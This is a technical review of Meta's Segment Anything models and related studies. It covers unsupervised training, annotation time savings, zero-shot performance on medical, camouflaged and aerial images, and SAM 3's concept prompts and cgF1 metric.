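Its model, UnSAM, starts from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled pictures that represents patches of the same object with similar numbers. The method first divides a picture into large regions. Within each region, it merges neighbouring patches that are similar enough, then lowers the similarity threshold and merges again. Each round adds another layer of masks, so an eye may become part of a head and the head part of a dog. This gives an average of 334 masks per picture. UnSAM trains on these masks and then on its own most confident predictions.

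UnSAM came close to the smallest SAM at finding everything in a picture, after training on 4% as many images. Its average recall across seven datasets was 41.1, against 42.1 for SAM. Average recall is the share of reference objects a model finds, averaged over several overlap thresholds, and it does not penalize masks that match no object. UnSAM did much better on object parts, scoring 52.7 to SAM's 28.3 on PartImageNet, but SAM did better on whole objects, scoring 49.6 to 42.0 on COCO.

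With a single click per object on COCO, SAM had an average IoU of 0.521, against 0.403 for a version of UnSAM trained on 1% of the images. When the Berkeley team added SA-1B's masks to UnSAM's training data, keeping the network and the number of images the same, its score rose to 0.524. The gap therefore came from the lack of labels rather than UnSAM's smaller network or smaller number of images. Raw pictures seem to be enough for learning which patches belong together, but learning which grouping a person means by a click still depends on examples derived from human labeling.

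The combined version also found more objects than SAM, with an average recall of 48.8, although it used only 1% of SA-1B's images. The two models differ in design, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that SA-1B was limited more by what its masks covered than by how many images it had. *Segment Anything without Supervision* is less convincing when it estimates that SAM's training data took over 20 minutes of manual labour per image. That may be true of the images people labelled, but not of the 11 million labelled automatically.

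### How much time SAM saves in labelling

Researchers who need a specialist model still have to label images for it, but SAM can speed up the labelling. Oehme, Boysen and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating segment anything models to accelerate segmentation annotation on agricultural image datasets*, timed 14 agricultural experts as they outlined the kernels on maize ears, using the different methods in random order. The experts took 9.7 seconds per kernel when drawing polygons and 2.1 seconds with SAM. SAM 2 can carry masks over from one picture to the next, and with it they took 1.6 seconds per kernel on the second picture of a pair.

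The experts did very little outlining in the SAM conditions. On the first picture of each pair, about 95% of the masks came from SAM's automatic grid, and the experts only accepted or rejected them. The grid works well when a picture consists mostly of the target objects. Kernels are also round and have clear edges, and Oehme and colleagues had tuned the grid's settings on other pictures of maize ears. On drone photographs of young maize plants with overlapping leaves, the SAM models reached an average overlap score of only 0.50, compared with 0.87 on kernels, so the savings would probably be much smaller.

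Other studies also found that SAM speeds up annotation. For *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026), an expert outlined snow avalanches in 25 satellite radar images both by hand and with a version of SAM adapted to radar, and was 60% faster with SAM at the median. In a test with 30 crowd workers, *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026) found that building masks from segments SAM had already produced was faster and more accurate than drawing polygons. According to *The Common Objects Underwater (COU) Dataset for Robust Underwater Object Detection* (2025), its annotators drew only boxes, at 12 to 15 seconds each, and SAM turned these into masks that could have taken more than two minutes each by hand.

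All of these comparisons set SAM against manual drawing, the slowest alternative. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of such studies, includes a comparison with a specialist tool. Five people labelled organoids, small clusters of cells grown in a laboratory, using either a SAM adapted to microscopy or CellPose, an established program for cells. Both took 0.7 seconds per object, so SAM had no speed advantage. The masks made with CellPose were slightly more accurate (0.76 against 0.72), but the adapted SAM did better on separate test images (0.51 against 0.42).

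Sporring also warns against judging the time saved on a whole project by the speed of the finished model, because somebody first had to label data and train the model. Some of the studies are also small. A timing test of MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, involved only two radiologists and ten tumour cases. The radiologists always did the tasks in the same order, so practice could account for part of the result.

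Model suggestions can slow annotators down. When Meta labelled video for *SAM 3* (2025), annotators who started from the model's proposals took 40% longer but found 9% more objects than those who started without them. Masks that people have barely checked may also not be good enough to train on. *Reducing manual workload in CT and MRI annotation* used SAM 2 to outline thigh bones, and only the masks with the most human correction produced a model as good as one trained on the existing reference masks.

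### SAM behind a detector

Developers quickly attached other models to SAM to supply the prompts and object labels that it lacks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2023), published within weeks of SAM's release, already covers systems for photo editing, style transfer, video tracking and 3D reconstruction. One of them, Inpaint Anything, removes objects from photographs. The user clicks on a passer-by, SAM returns a mask, and a second model fills the masked area with plausible background. If the user also types "a bench", an image generator paints a bench there instead.

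*Grounded SAM* (2024) describes the best-known combination. Grounding DINO, a detector, takes a phrase and draws boxes around the objects that match it, and SAM turns each box into a mask. On 25 datasets for which neither model was specially trained, the pair did better than earlier models that named and outlined objects in one network. Swapping in a version of SAM with finer masks raised the score again without changing the detector.

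The paper also argues for building vision systems out of parts. It claims that developers with *n* models could once do *n* tasks, but can now do up to 2ⁿ − 1 by combining the models, which would be seven tasks for three models. Many of those combinations would do nothing useful, and the count ignores how errors accumulate. If a detector finds 80% of the objects and SAM outlines 90% of those well, the whole system succeeds on 72%. When the detector misses an object, SAM has no box from which to outline it.

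Mintun and colleagues had measured SAM's performance as the second part of such a chain. They gave SAM the boxes from a detector trained on COCO, so that only the masks differed. SAM's AP was 46.5, compared with 51.0 for the detector's own masks. On LVIS, which has better reference outlines, the scores were closer, at 44.7 for SAM and 46.6 for the detector. Yet human raters scored SAM's masks on LVIS photographs slightly higher than the detector's. The researchers suspect that the detector had learned the peculiarities of the datasets' outlines, which SAM could not copy because it had never trained on them. A developer who swaps SAM into an existing system may therefore see the benchmark score fall even though the masks have improved.

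### From masks to three-dimensional shapes

A mask covers only what the camera sees. In November 2025 Meta released SAM 3D, which takes a photograph and the mask of one object and predicts the object's full shape, including the hidden back, as well as its surface texture and position in the scene. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025, *SAM 3D*) faced a worse shortage of data than SAM's makers had, because most people can trace the outline of a chair, but few can build a 3D model of one, and a skilled artist may need hours.

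Their data engine therefore had people choose shapes instead of drawing them. An annotator saw a photograph with one object marked, picked the best match from eight candidate shapes and graded it. If the grade was high enough, a person turned and moved the shape until it fitted the scene. Rejected shapes served as examples of what the model should avoid. When none of the candidates was good enough, professional artists built some of the hardest objects by hand. At first the candidates came mostly from older models and searches of existing 3D collections. Later the team's own best model took over, and it ended up supplying about 80% of the annotated data. The engine produced about 3.1 million shapes for almost a million photographs.

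Before it trained on any of this, the model had trained on 2.7 million computer-made objects, first on their own and then pasted into photographs. Chen and colleagues measured what each stage added by testing the model on 1,000 objects that artists had modelled from photographs, using a three-dimensional version of IoU that compares volumes instead of areas. The model scored 0.17 after the synthetic stages and 0.23 after training on real photographs. The best earlier model scored 0.15.

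People preferred SAM 3D's objects to those of its competitors by about five to one, and its whole scenes by six to one. This test is less demanding than it appears, because the developers had trained the model on the same kind of human choices, and people can still prefer a chair whose back is plausible but wrong. The volume scores are less encouraging. An overlap of 0.23 is low, even considering that the artists also had to guess at the hidden side. SAM 3D's advantage lies in ordinary photographs, where other things partly cover the object. On pictures of single objects without clutter, it was roughly level with its rivals.

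As with SA-1B, more output from the same data engine was not enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues only ran their engine for longer, each additional round helped less than the one before. Progress stayed steady when they both enlarged the synthetic training and added new training stages.

An outside test suggests that SAM 3D is useful beyond the objects it was built around. Yao, Mou and Li (2025), in *SAM 3D for 3D Object Reconstruction from Remote Sensing Images*, applied it to overhead images of buildings in New York and found sharper edges and more coherent roofs than with TRELLIS, an earlier general model. But their two scores compare how the results look and do not measure whether the roofs have the right height, which a city planner would also want to know.

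### Use in scientific imaging

Biologists can now use SAM without writing code. *SAMJ* (2025) adds it to ImageJ/Fiji, a widely used program for analysing microscope images. Once the program has computed the image embedding, each click returns a mask in about 0.1 seconds. QuPath and Napari, two other programs for biological images, already had SAM.

Raw scientific images are often harder to segment than the pictures people label by hand. Mukherjee, Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Segmentation of Scientific Images without AI-Ready Data* that user-prompted models trained on everyday photographs often fail on such images. Several of them work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which has since taken part in SYNAPS-I, a much larger project that retrains the models first. Berkeley Lab's *how a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation*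 (2026) describes the project as an attempt to turn petabytes of images from X-ray and neutron facilities into usable knowledge.

According to Meta (2026), the SYNAPS-I team retrained SAM 3 and DINOv3, a successor of the network behind UnSAM, on images from these facilities. SAM 3 supplies the outlines, and DINOv3 helps identify what each structure is. The team used the pair on X-ray scans of grapevine stems to see which of the tiny water-carrying tubes dry out during a drought. Experts had needed a month to label the scan from a single point in time. The new system returns a labelled 3D image in about 15 minutes, while the experiment is still running.

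A change of that size would let researchers watch a plant dry out instead of comparing a few snapshots. However, the figure comes from Meta, which makes the models. It compares a month of human work with 15 minutes on a system of 300 high-end graphics processors, after the team had retrained both models. Meta gives no accuracy figure. The most useful one for plant scientists would be how often the system and an expert agree on which tubes in the same stem are dry.

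## Zero-shot transfer: how well the model handles unfamiliar images

When Meta released the first SAM, it promised that the model could outline objects without further training, even in microscope images. The SYNAPS-I team still retrained SAM 3 before using it on scans of grapevine stems. How well SAM works without retraining depends on what is unfamiliar about the images.

Zero-shot transfer can mean success on a new image, a new kind of image, or a new task. A photograph taken yesterday is a new image, though usually of a familiar kind. An ultrasound scan is a new kind of image because its bright and dark patches record echoes of sound. Tracing edges is a new task for a model that has only learned to return masks.

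SAM trained on the 11 million photographs in SA-1B, so few everyday scenes can be entirely unfamiliar to it. Mintun and colleagues therefore included underwater pictures and pictures from head-mounted cameras in their tests. To their knowledge, SA-1B contains neither, though this is hard to verify for so many photographs. Checking is harder still for later models. *MedSAM3* (2025), which tests SAM 3 on medical images, warns that SAM 3 may already have trained on some of the test data.

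Even the 11 million photographs in SA-1B leave a lot out. They show surfaces that reflect light, whereas a CT scan shows a slice through a body. Photographers also tend to make their subject stand out, so moths that blend into tree bark are probably rare in the dataset.

### One click on 23 datasets

For their main test, Mintun and colleagues assembled 23 datasets outside SAM's training data, with images of street scenes, paintings, cell nuclei, felled logs, underwater litter and other subjects. For each object, software clicked once in the middle of the reference mask and calculated the IoU between that mask and the one SAM ranked highest. They mainly compared SAM with RITM, which returns a single mask and was the strongest of the earlier interactive programs they tried.

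SAM had a higher average IoU than RITM on 16 of the 23 datasets, in one case by about 0.47. When the software used whichever of SAM's three masks fitted best, SAM scored higher on all 23. This gives SAM three attempts to RITM's one, but it is the more realistic comparison when a person can choose among the masks on a screen.

People rated the masks from 1 to 10 on seven datasets. SAM's averages fell between 7 and 9, a range the rating guidelines describe as an identifiable object with small and rare errors. The raters scored SAM higher than RITM on all seven, even on a collection of paintings where RITM had the higher IoU.

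SAM's lead grew when the clicks landed at random points on the object, as they might when a user is in a hurry. It shrank as the number of clicks rose from one to nine. SAM's main advantage was therefore in inferring which object a user wants when it has very little information.

### Tasks SAM had not trained for

Edge detection means finding the lines in a picture where one thing ends and another begins. The standard test is BSDS500, a set of photographs with these lines drawn by people. Mintun and colleagues prompted SAM with a 16-by-16 grid of points, which gave 768 masks per photograph, and removed duplicates. A simple filter then marked the places where the mask probabilities changed sharply. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of predicted edges that are correct with the share of human-drawn edges found.

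| Method | Year | Trained on BSDS500? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel filter | 1968 | No | 0.539 |
| Canny | 1986 | No | 0.600 |
| HED | 2015 | Yes | 0.788 |
| EDTER | 2022 | Yes | 0.840 |
| SAM | 2023 | No | 0.768 |

SAM came close to HED, an early neural network for edge detection, but stayed well behind EDTER, the best specialist. It lost points mainly by marking too many edges, including some sensible ones that the annotators had not drawn. At the setting where half of its predicted edges were correct, SAM found 92.8% of the reference edges, compared with 93.0% for EDTER. A specialist trained on BSDS500 can learn which edges the dataset's annotators tend to leave out, but SAM was not trained on that dataset.

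The researchers did much of the work of adapting SAM to this task by designing the grid and the filter. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, tried the more obvious approach of prompting SAM 3 with the word "edges". SAM 3 returned no match in any of the test photographs and scored 0.035. The newer model did far worse than the 2023 one on the same dataset because it was prompted differently, so a zero-shot score for a new task depends on the prompting method as well as on the model.

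Mintun and colleagues had no written descriptions of their masks, so they trained their experimental text version of SAM using CLIP, a model that converts pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. During training, they prompted SAM with CLIP's numbers for a picture of each object, and at test time they used CLIP's numbers for a phrase instead. In their examples, SAM could outline "a wheel" or a "beaver tooth grille", and an extra click often fixed its mistakes. They gave no score for this version, so the examples show only that the approach can work.

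### Why people can prefer the mask with the lower score

When SAM drew masks inside a detector's boxes, its AP was lower than the detector's, yet people preferred SAM's masks. The two results can differ because AP measures how well masks match the reference masks, including any flaws in them.

Suppose a slatted bench covers 1,000 pixels, and 220 pixels of grass show through the gaps. LVIS masks cannot contain holes, so the reference mask covers all 1,220 pixels. Most people would prefer a mask that correctly leaves out the grass, but its IoU is 1,000/1,220, or 0.82, so it counts as a miss at the three strictest of the ten thresholds. A detector trained on thousands of LVIS masks can learn to fill in the gaps and score close to 1.

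The results by object size suggest that the reference masks had a large effect on SAM's scores. For large objects, SAM trailed the detector by 7.2 AP on COCO but only 0.8 on LVIS, which has more careful outlines. The datasets also have different categories, so the comparison isn't exact. But Mintun and colleagues also had people rate the datasets' reference masks, and COCO's got relatively low ratings.

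A small AP deficit against a model trained on the same dataset is therefore weak evidence that a zero-shot model draws worse masks. Large deficits still count against it. Human ratings also have limits, since judging whether a crisp outline in a brain scan follows the tumour takes medical training, unlike judging a mask of a bench.

### Medical scans

About two weeks after SAM's release, a team at Duke University published the first version of *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis*. The team tested SAM on 28 tasks, such as outlining the liver or a breast tumour, using 19 sets of X-ray, MRI, CT, ultrasound and PET images. Software used the reference masks to place the clicks and boxes that prompted SAM.

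| Model and prompt | Average IoU over the 28 tasks |
|---|---|
| RITM, one click | 0.13 |
| SimpleClick, one click | 0.19 |
| FocalClick, one click | 0.22 |
| SAM, one click | 0.46 |
| SAM, one click, best of three masks | 0.51 |
| SAM, one box | 0.59 |
| SAM, one box around each separate part | 0.65 |

With one click, SAM beat all three older interactive programs on 24 of the 28 tasks. It was still often too inaccurate to be useful. Its average IoU with a single prompt ranged from 0.11 on MRI scans of the spine to 0.87 on X-rays of the hip.

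The Duke team noticed that SAM's top-ranked mask was usually a connected region of similar brightness that contrasted with its surroundings. This works for a hip bone, which is bright against the soft tissue, but not for a brain tumour made up of several tissues that look different. SAM barely improved after the second or third click, while SimpleClick and RITM kept improving and outperformed it from the fifth click on.

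Other tests from 2023 gave much the same results, according to *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a review from July 2026. SAM did well on high-contrast objects with clear boundaries and struggled with small lesions, low contrast and 3D scans. It did better on chest X-rays and skin images than on abdominal CT scans and tissue slides.

SAM's successors reduced some of these weaknesses. Chakrabarty and Soni (2025), in *Comparing SAM 2 and SAM 3 for Zero-Shot Segmentation*, gave both models identical prompts on 16 medical datasets with 54 kinds of structure, and switched off SAM 3's text input. They used the Dice score, the overlap measure behind SAM's dice loss. It looks higher than IoU: an IoU of 0.50 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67. These are some of their results for the first image of each scan, where the model received its prompt:

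| Structure | SAM 2, one click | SAM 3, one click | SAM 2, box | SAM 3, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle of the heart (MRI) | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Bladder (CT) | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Pancreas (CT) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Lung tumour (CT) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Thyroid (ultrasound) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Left carotid artery (ultrasound) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

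Given a single click, SAM 3 segments most anatomical structures much more accurately than SAM 2, but both models fail almost completely on the thyroid and the carotid artery. For the harder structures, drawing a box improves results far more than switching from SAM 2 to SAM 3.

The box scores are less impressive than they look, because the software drew each box tightly around the reference mask, and a tight box already contains much of the information needed to find the organ's outline. An upright oval fills about 79% of such a box, so a program that marked the whole box as "organ" would get a Dice score of 0.88. The bladder is often roughly oval in a CT slice, so a score of 0.88 there may be little evidence of SAM 3's ability. Filling the box would work much worse for an irregular organ such as the pancreas.

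A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and doctors usually need the whole organ outlined. SAM 2 and SAM 3 treat the stack as a video and carry the mask from one slice to the next. In *Automatic Segmentation of 3D CT scans with SAM2 using a zero-shot approach*, López Escoriza and Amargant Alvarez (2026) say SAM 2's main limitation here is that it has no built-in way to account for volume. They found that it could still produce coherent 3D masks if they carefully organised how it moved through the slices.

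A model can segment the first image of a scan or video well and still fail on the rest. On MRI scans of the bladder, SAM 3 scored 0.91 on the first slice when prompted with a box but only 0.07 over the whole scan, where SAM 2 scored 0.77. On ultrasound scans of the left carotid artery, SAM 2 fell from 0.64 to 0.06, while SAM 3 stayed at 0.57. In videos of gallbladder surgery, neither model scored above 0.02 on the cystic duct, a thin tube, even when it started from a perfect mask. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Chakrabarty and Soni still recommend SAM 3 as the default for most medical tasks, but a user could not have known in advance which scans it would fail to track.

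SAM 3 also accepts text prompts, which would save doctors from drawing boxes, but so far these work poorly on medical images. In *More than Segmentation*, Dong (2025) tested SAM 3 on images from robotic surgery and found that it generally did better than SAM 2 with clicks and boxes but performed badly with text. *MedSAM3* reports uneven results from text alone and a large improvement when the user adds a box.

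*Is segmentation solved?* (2026), the paper that addresses this report's question most directly, compares five general models on head and neck tumours, a task none of them was trained on. The original SAM, its medical version MedSAM, and nnInteractive, a promptable model for medical scans, received boxes as prompts. UniverSeg and SegGPT instead received example images with masks, and both scored low in every setting.

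When the researchers gradually enlarged the boxes to twice the tightest possible size, the accuracy of all three box-prompted models dropped notably. Conventional networks trained specifically on these tumours were more stable and clinically reliable. The study did not include SAM 2 or SAM 3, which might have done better. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) found that SAM 3 beat SAM 2 on 10 of 13 sets of lesion images, but it used tight boxes on every slice, which it describes as less practical in real clinical work. The head-and-neck study's looser boxes are closer to what a busy doctor would draw.

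### Camouflage, glass and views from above

SAM also has trouble with some ordinary photographs. *Don't waste SAM* (2026) lists shadows, camouflaged objects, transparent materials such as glass, blurred boundaries and small disconnected parts among the first model's weaknesses. It attributes the trouble with shadows to training on foreground objects.

Wu and colleagues tested whether SAM 3 still has these problems and found that it often locates such objects but leaves them out of its output. SAM 3 estimates the probability that the thing named in the prompt appears anywhere in the picture, then multiplies the score of every object it has found by this estimate, so a low estimate suppresses them all.

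On COD10K, a set of photographs of camouflaged animals and other hidden objects, SAM 3 detected a "camouflaged object" in only 2% of the pictures, and its average IoU was 0.01. When Wu and colleagues fixed the model's presence estimate at 1 and changed nothing else, the average IoU rose to 0.47. SAM 3 detected a match in 67% of the pictures when the prompt was the animal's name, but in only 6% when the prompt was "camouflaged animal". The map it computes before applying the estimate was about equally good with either prompt, with an IoU of 0.80 for the name and 0.77 for the phrase.

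Results for glass were similar. SAM 3 found the glass in 93% of the test pictures when prompted with "glass", but in 1% when prompted with "see-through object". Its underlying maps had similar IoUs for the two prompts, 0.88 and 0.84. So by 2026, the difficulty with glass and camouflaged animals was more in matching the outlines to a phrase than in drawing them.

Fixing the estimate at 1 is not a practical solution. With this setting, SAM 3 reported 91% of the things that were present across the tests by Wu and colleagues, up from 36%. But when the prompt named something that was not in the picture, it correctly returned nothing only 22% of the time, down from almost 100%. A robot using this setting to look for glass doors would often detect doors that aren't there.

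*TAG* (2026) also found that SAM 3's errors on new datasets usually involve missing whole objects or assigning them to the wrong category. When the researchers kept SAM 3's masks for ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, but gave them the correct categories, the average IoU rose by 47.2 points out of 100. This is the most that better recognition could add, since the correct categories came from the reference labels, but it suggests that the outlines were mostly good.

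SAM 3's errors on aerial and satellite images are harder to fix. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested the model on detecting 20 kinds of object in such images. With text prompts alone, its average precision (AP) was 16.8 at a lenient overlap threshold. Removing its detections of categories that were not in the image raised this only to 19.2, so these false alarms explain little of the low score. Showing SAM 3 an example of the object helped far more. It could find many of the objects but did not recognise them from their names.

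### What some extra training changes

A model that works on a new kind of image without further training can help a biologist who has just installed a new microscope and has no labelled images yet. Many hospitals and laboratories already have some labels, so they could also use a model that needs a little training first. SAM's supporters can concede many of the failures above and still argue that SAM is general in the weaker sense that it works on new kinds of images after a little training.

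MedSAM was the most influential early attempt to adapt SAM to medicine. Its developers continued SAM's training on more than 1.5 million medical images with masks, from ten kinds of imaging. That is a very large collection by medical standards, but it has only about 0.14% as many masks as SA-1B. The benefit varied even within one disease. In *Is segmentation solved?*, MedSAM did better than SAM on the original tumours, but SAM did slightly better on lymph nodes to which the cancer had spread.

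A later version, MedSAM2, is SAM 2 fine-tuned on 3D scans. *Automated workflow for target volume propagation*, a 2026 study of radiotherapy for lung tumours, compared MedSAM2 with nnInteractive and chose nnInteractive because it performed better.

Extra training helped most with text prompts. SAM 3 failed badly when researchers used text prompts to ask it for polyps, small growths in the bowel. The retrained model in *Medical SAM3* (2026) reached Dice scores of 0.88 and 0.86 on two polyp datasets left out of its training. This fits the finding that SAM 3 is often better at outlining objects than at matching words to them.

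*SegBanana* (2026) found that specialised medical models did well on the kinds of data they were trained on and worse on other data. Its own method, which steers a general text-and-image model without any training, averaged a Dice score of 0.77 over eight medical datasets, against 0.63 for the medical model BiomedParse. Medical models still scored higher on four of the eight, in several cases after training on data from those same datasets.

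*SAMRI-3D* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a version of SAM 2 for 3D MRI scans, which scored 0.79 on eight datasets it had not trained on, about the same as on familiar ones. Its lead over a SAM 2 retrained in a simpler way was too small to be statistically significant with only eight datasets. All the models compared did poorly on a scattered brain tumour and on thin cartilage, so extra training did not remove the old difficulty with diffuse and thin targets.

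A little extra training greatly improves SAM 3's results on camouflage, glass, mirrors, shadows and edges. Wu and colleagues added a module with about 3% as many weights as SAM 3 itself and trained it in 17 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. The average score over seven such tasks rose from 46.5 to 90.5 out of 100. On BSDS500, an edge-detection benchmark, the adapted model scored 0.856, above EDTER's 0.840. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the annotators' habits, since the module was trained on the same benchmarks' training images. However, the adapted model also did better than the other promptable models on six further datasets.

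This kind of training can make a model less general. When Wu and colleagues retrained SAM 3 itself on the seven tasks, its score on its own benchmark fell from 53.9 to 48.7 with full retraining, and to 45.8 with a lighter method. They avoid this loss by running a separate, specialised module alongside an unchanged SAM 3.

Borst and Kounev (2026), in *Are General-Purpose Vision Models All We Need for 2D Medical Image Segmentation?*, tested a different kind of generality by comparing five network designs made for medical images with six made for everyday photographs. They trained every design separately on images of skin lesions, bowel polyps and heart ultrasounds, keeping conditions as similar as possible.

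| Design | Average Dice over three datasets | Dice on polyps |
|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose designs | 0.907–0.910 | 0.891–0.897 |
| Swin-UMamba (medical) | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| HiFormer (medical) | 0.888 | 0.846 |
| Three other medical designs | up to 0.879 | 0.825–0.833 |

All six general-purpose designs outperformed the medical ones, though their lead over Swin-UMamba was tiny. Three of the other medical designs were at a disadvantage, because HiFormer and one other worked internally on much smaller images, and the third had no version already trained on everyday photographs. The study therefore gives good reason to try an existing general design before inventing a medical one, but it doesn't show that medical designs are worse in principle.

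These results also do not show that one model can do everything. None of the six general-purpose designs is a version of SAM, and each needed separate training for skin, polyps and hearts. Only the design and the starting weights carried over from everyday photographs. The polyp dataset had only 945 pictures, so the labelling was modest. But even the best design scored only 0.66 on non-neoplastic polyps, which rarely turn into cancer.

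## From outlines to named concepts: SAM 2 and SAM 3

A farmer might want to track every sheep in a video of a flock. The original SAM could outline any sheep the farmer clicked on, but it treated each frame as a separate photograph, so the farmer would have to click on the sheep again in the next frame. The released model also didn't accept the word "sheep" as a prompt, so each animal needed its own click. Meta addressed the first problem with SAM 2 in 2024 and the second with SAM 3 in November 2025.

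### A memory of past frames

SAM 2 accepts the same clicks, boxes and rough masks as SAM, and it adds a memory. After outlining a sheep in one frame, it combines the mask with the frame's image embedding and stores the result. The next frame's embedding uses attention to draw information from these memories. Patches that match the sheep's earlier appearance end up with different numbers from those for the surrounding grass, so the decoder can outline the sheep without a new click. Researchers call the resulting series of masks a masklet. If the masklet drifts onto a neighbouring sheep, the user can correct it with a click on any frame.

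SAM had to return a mask for every prompt, but an object in a video can disappear from view. SAM 2 therefore also estimates whether the object is visible in each frame. It can return no mask while a sheep is behind a shed, then find the sheep again when it reappears.

Clicks can also stay ambiguous over time. If a user clicks on a tyre at the edge of the picture and the rest of the bicycle then comes into view, the user could have meant the tyre or the whole bicycle. SAM 2 predicts several masks for each frame and, unless the user clicks again, carries forward the one with the highest estimated IoU.

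*SAM 3* compares all three generations on still images from 37 datasets. The average IoU after one click was 0.585 for SAM, 0.664 for an updated SAM 2 and 0.661 for SAM 3. After five clicks, SAM 3 led SAM 2 by less than 0.01. On average, outlining a single object that a user points to had almost stopped improving between SAM 2 and SAM 3, although Chakrabarty and Soni found much larger gains on medical scans. SAM 3's main advance is in a different task.

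### One prompt for every matching object

Meta's researchers call the new task promptable concept segmentation. Given an image or a video of up to 30 seconds, the model must find, outline and track every object that matches the user's concept prompt. The prompt is a short noun phrase (such as "striped cat"), an example object, or both.

The older task is called promptable visual segmentation. If a user draws a box around one dog in a park, SAM and SAM 2 outline that dog. SAM 3 can do the same, but it can also take the dog as an example and outline every dog in the park. If it includes a fox by mistake, the user can draw a box around the fox and mark it as a negative example.

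*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) illustrates the change with photographs of an orchard. SAM 2 outlines one apple after a user draws a box around it, while SAM 3 outlines all of them when the prompt is "ripe apples". SAM 3 still accepts clicks and boxes and tracks objects with SAM 2's method, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that experience with SAM 2 doesn't carry over.

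Concept prompts, however, introduce a new kind of mistake. Unlike a click on an object, a phrase may describe something that isn't in the picture, and a model that always returned a mask would then outline the wrong thing.

### Whether it is there, and where

SAM 3 has about 850 million weights, including about 450 million in its image encoder and 300 million in its text encoder. Both encoders come from Meta's Perception Encoder, which was trained on 5.4 billion pictures paired with text, in much the same way as CLIP.

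Meta's researchers also tried building a detector on the type of image encoder that SAM 2 uses, which locates things well but did not learn from text. This detector reached an AP of 22.0 on a test that includes sketches, cartoons and paintings of everyday objects, while the version with the Perception Encoder and the same text encoder reached 39.6. This fits the earlier finding that SAM's features represent the boundaries between things much better than the similarities between them.

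The detector first adds information from the prompt to the image embedding, so the numbers for a patch of brown fur depend on whether the prompt was "dog" or "bench". Next, 200 object queries, which are lists of numbers similar to SAM's output tokens, search the embedding. Each query proposes one object, with a box, a mask and a score for how well the object matches the prompt.

These queries would otherwise have two conflicting jobs. To recognise a small brown shape as a dog, it helps to take in the whole scene, including the person holding a lead. To outline the shape, a query has to concentrate on a small area. SAM 3 therefore leaves recognition to a separate presence token. Its output, the presence score, is the estimate that Wu and colleagues fixed at 1 in their tests on camouflaged animals. The model multiplies it by each object's own score:

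final score = presence score × object score

Suppose a photograph shows a fox in the snow and the user types "dog". One query fits the fox closely and has an object score of 0.9, but the presence score is only 0.2. The final score is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so SAM 3 returns nothing. If the user types "fox" and the presence score is 0.95, the same query's final score is 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86, and SAM 3 returns the mask.

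The object scores are trained only on pictures that contain the concept. If the concept is "dog", each score can therefore estimate whether a candidate object is a dog, assuming there is one in the picture, while the presence token predicts whether there is one at all.

Overriding the presence score makes sense when the object is already known to be in the picture. In a counting test where every picture contained the objects to be counted, SAM 3 counted correctly in 94.0% of the pictures without the presence score and 89.3% with it.

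Counting was another problem because SAM 3 tends to outline both the individual objects and the group. Suppose a penguin's mask covers 100 pixels and the mask of its group covers 1,000. Their IoU is 0.1, so the usual filter for duplicates keeps both. Meta's researchers instead divided the overlap by the area of the smaller mask, which gives 1.0 and shows that one mask lies inside the other. Removing such duplicates raised the share of correct counts from 84.8% to 94.0%.

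### A score for both questions

AP is a poor fit for this task. It averages scores over categories, and in a test with tens of thousands of phrases, most phrases appear only once, so their scores are mostly noise. AP also depends only on how a model ranks its masks, so a model can score well even if its confidence values are useless for deciding which masks to show a user.

Meta's researchers therefore defined a new score, classification-gated F1 or cgF1. It multiplies a location score by a recognition score, counting only masks with a confidence above 0.5.

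The location part uses only the picture-phrase pairs in which the object is present. It compares the masks that fit with the errors:

F1 = 2 × correct masks / (2 × correct masks + false masks + missed objects)

If a picture contains four dogs and SAM 3 returns four masks, three of which fit, there are three correct masks, one false mask and one missed dog, so F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. The researchers pool these counts over the whole test and average the resulting F1 scores over the same ten IoU thresholds as in AP.

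The recognition part ignores the quality of the masks and asks only whether the model returned any. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 100 picture-phrase pairs match, and the model labels 17 of them "yes" but also labels 3 of the other 80 "yes". The MCC is (17 × 77 − 3 × 3)/1,600, or about 0.81. The model's answers are 94% correct, but that percentage overstates its ability, because labeling every pair "no" would be 80% correct.

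In one of the paper's comparisons, SAM 3 has a location score of 0.659 and a recognition score of 0.82, so its cgF1 is 0.659 × 0.82 × 100 = 54.0. Multiplying two fairly good scores gives a mediocre result, and a cgF1 of 54.0 doesn't mean that 54% of the system's answers are right.

### Teaching the model what is not there

Training SAM 3 required pictures with every object that matched a phrase outlined, and pictures confirmed to contain no matching object. Meta built another data engine to produce them. One model captions a picture, and another extracts noun phrases from the caption. A third model, which was SAM 3 itself for most of the project, proposes masks for each phrase. A verifier then accepts or rejects each mask, and a second check determines whether any matching object was missed. People correct the picture-phrase pairs that fail these checks.

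| Phase | Who checked the masks | New picture-phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 4.3 million |
| 2 | People and AI verifiers | 122 million |
| 3 | Mostly AI verifiers, with pictures from 15 sources | 19.5 million |
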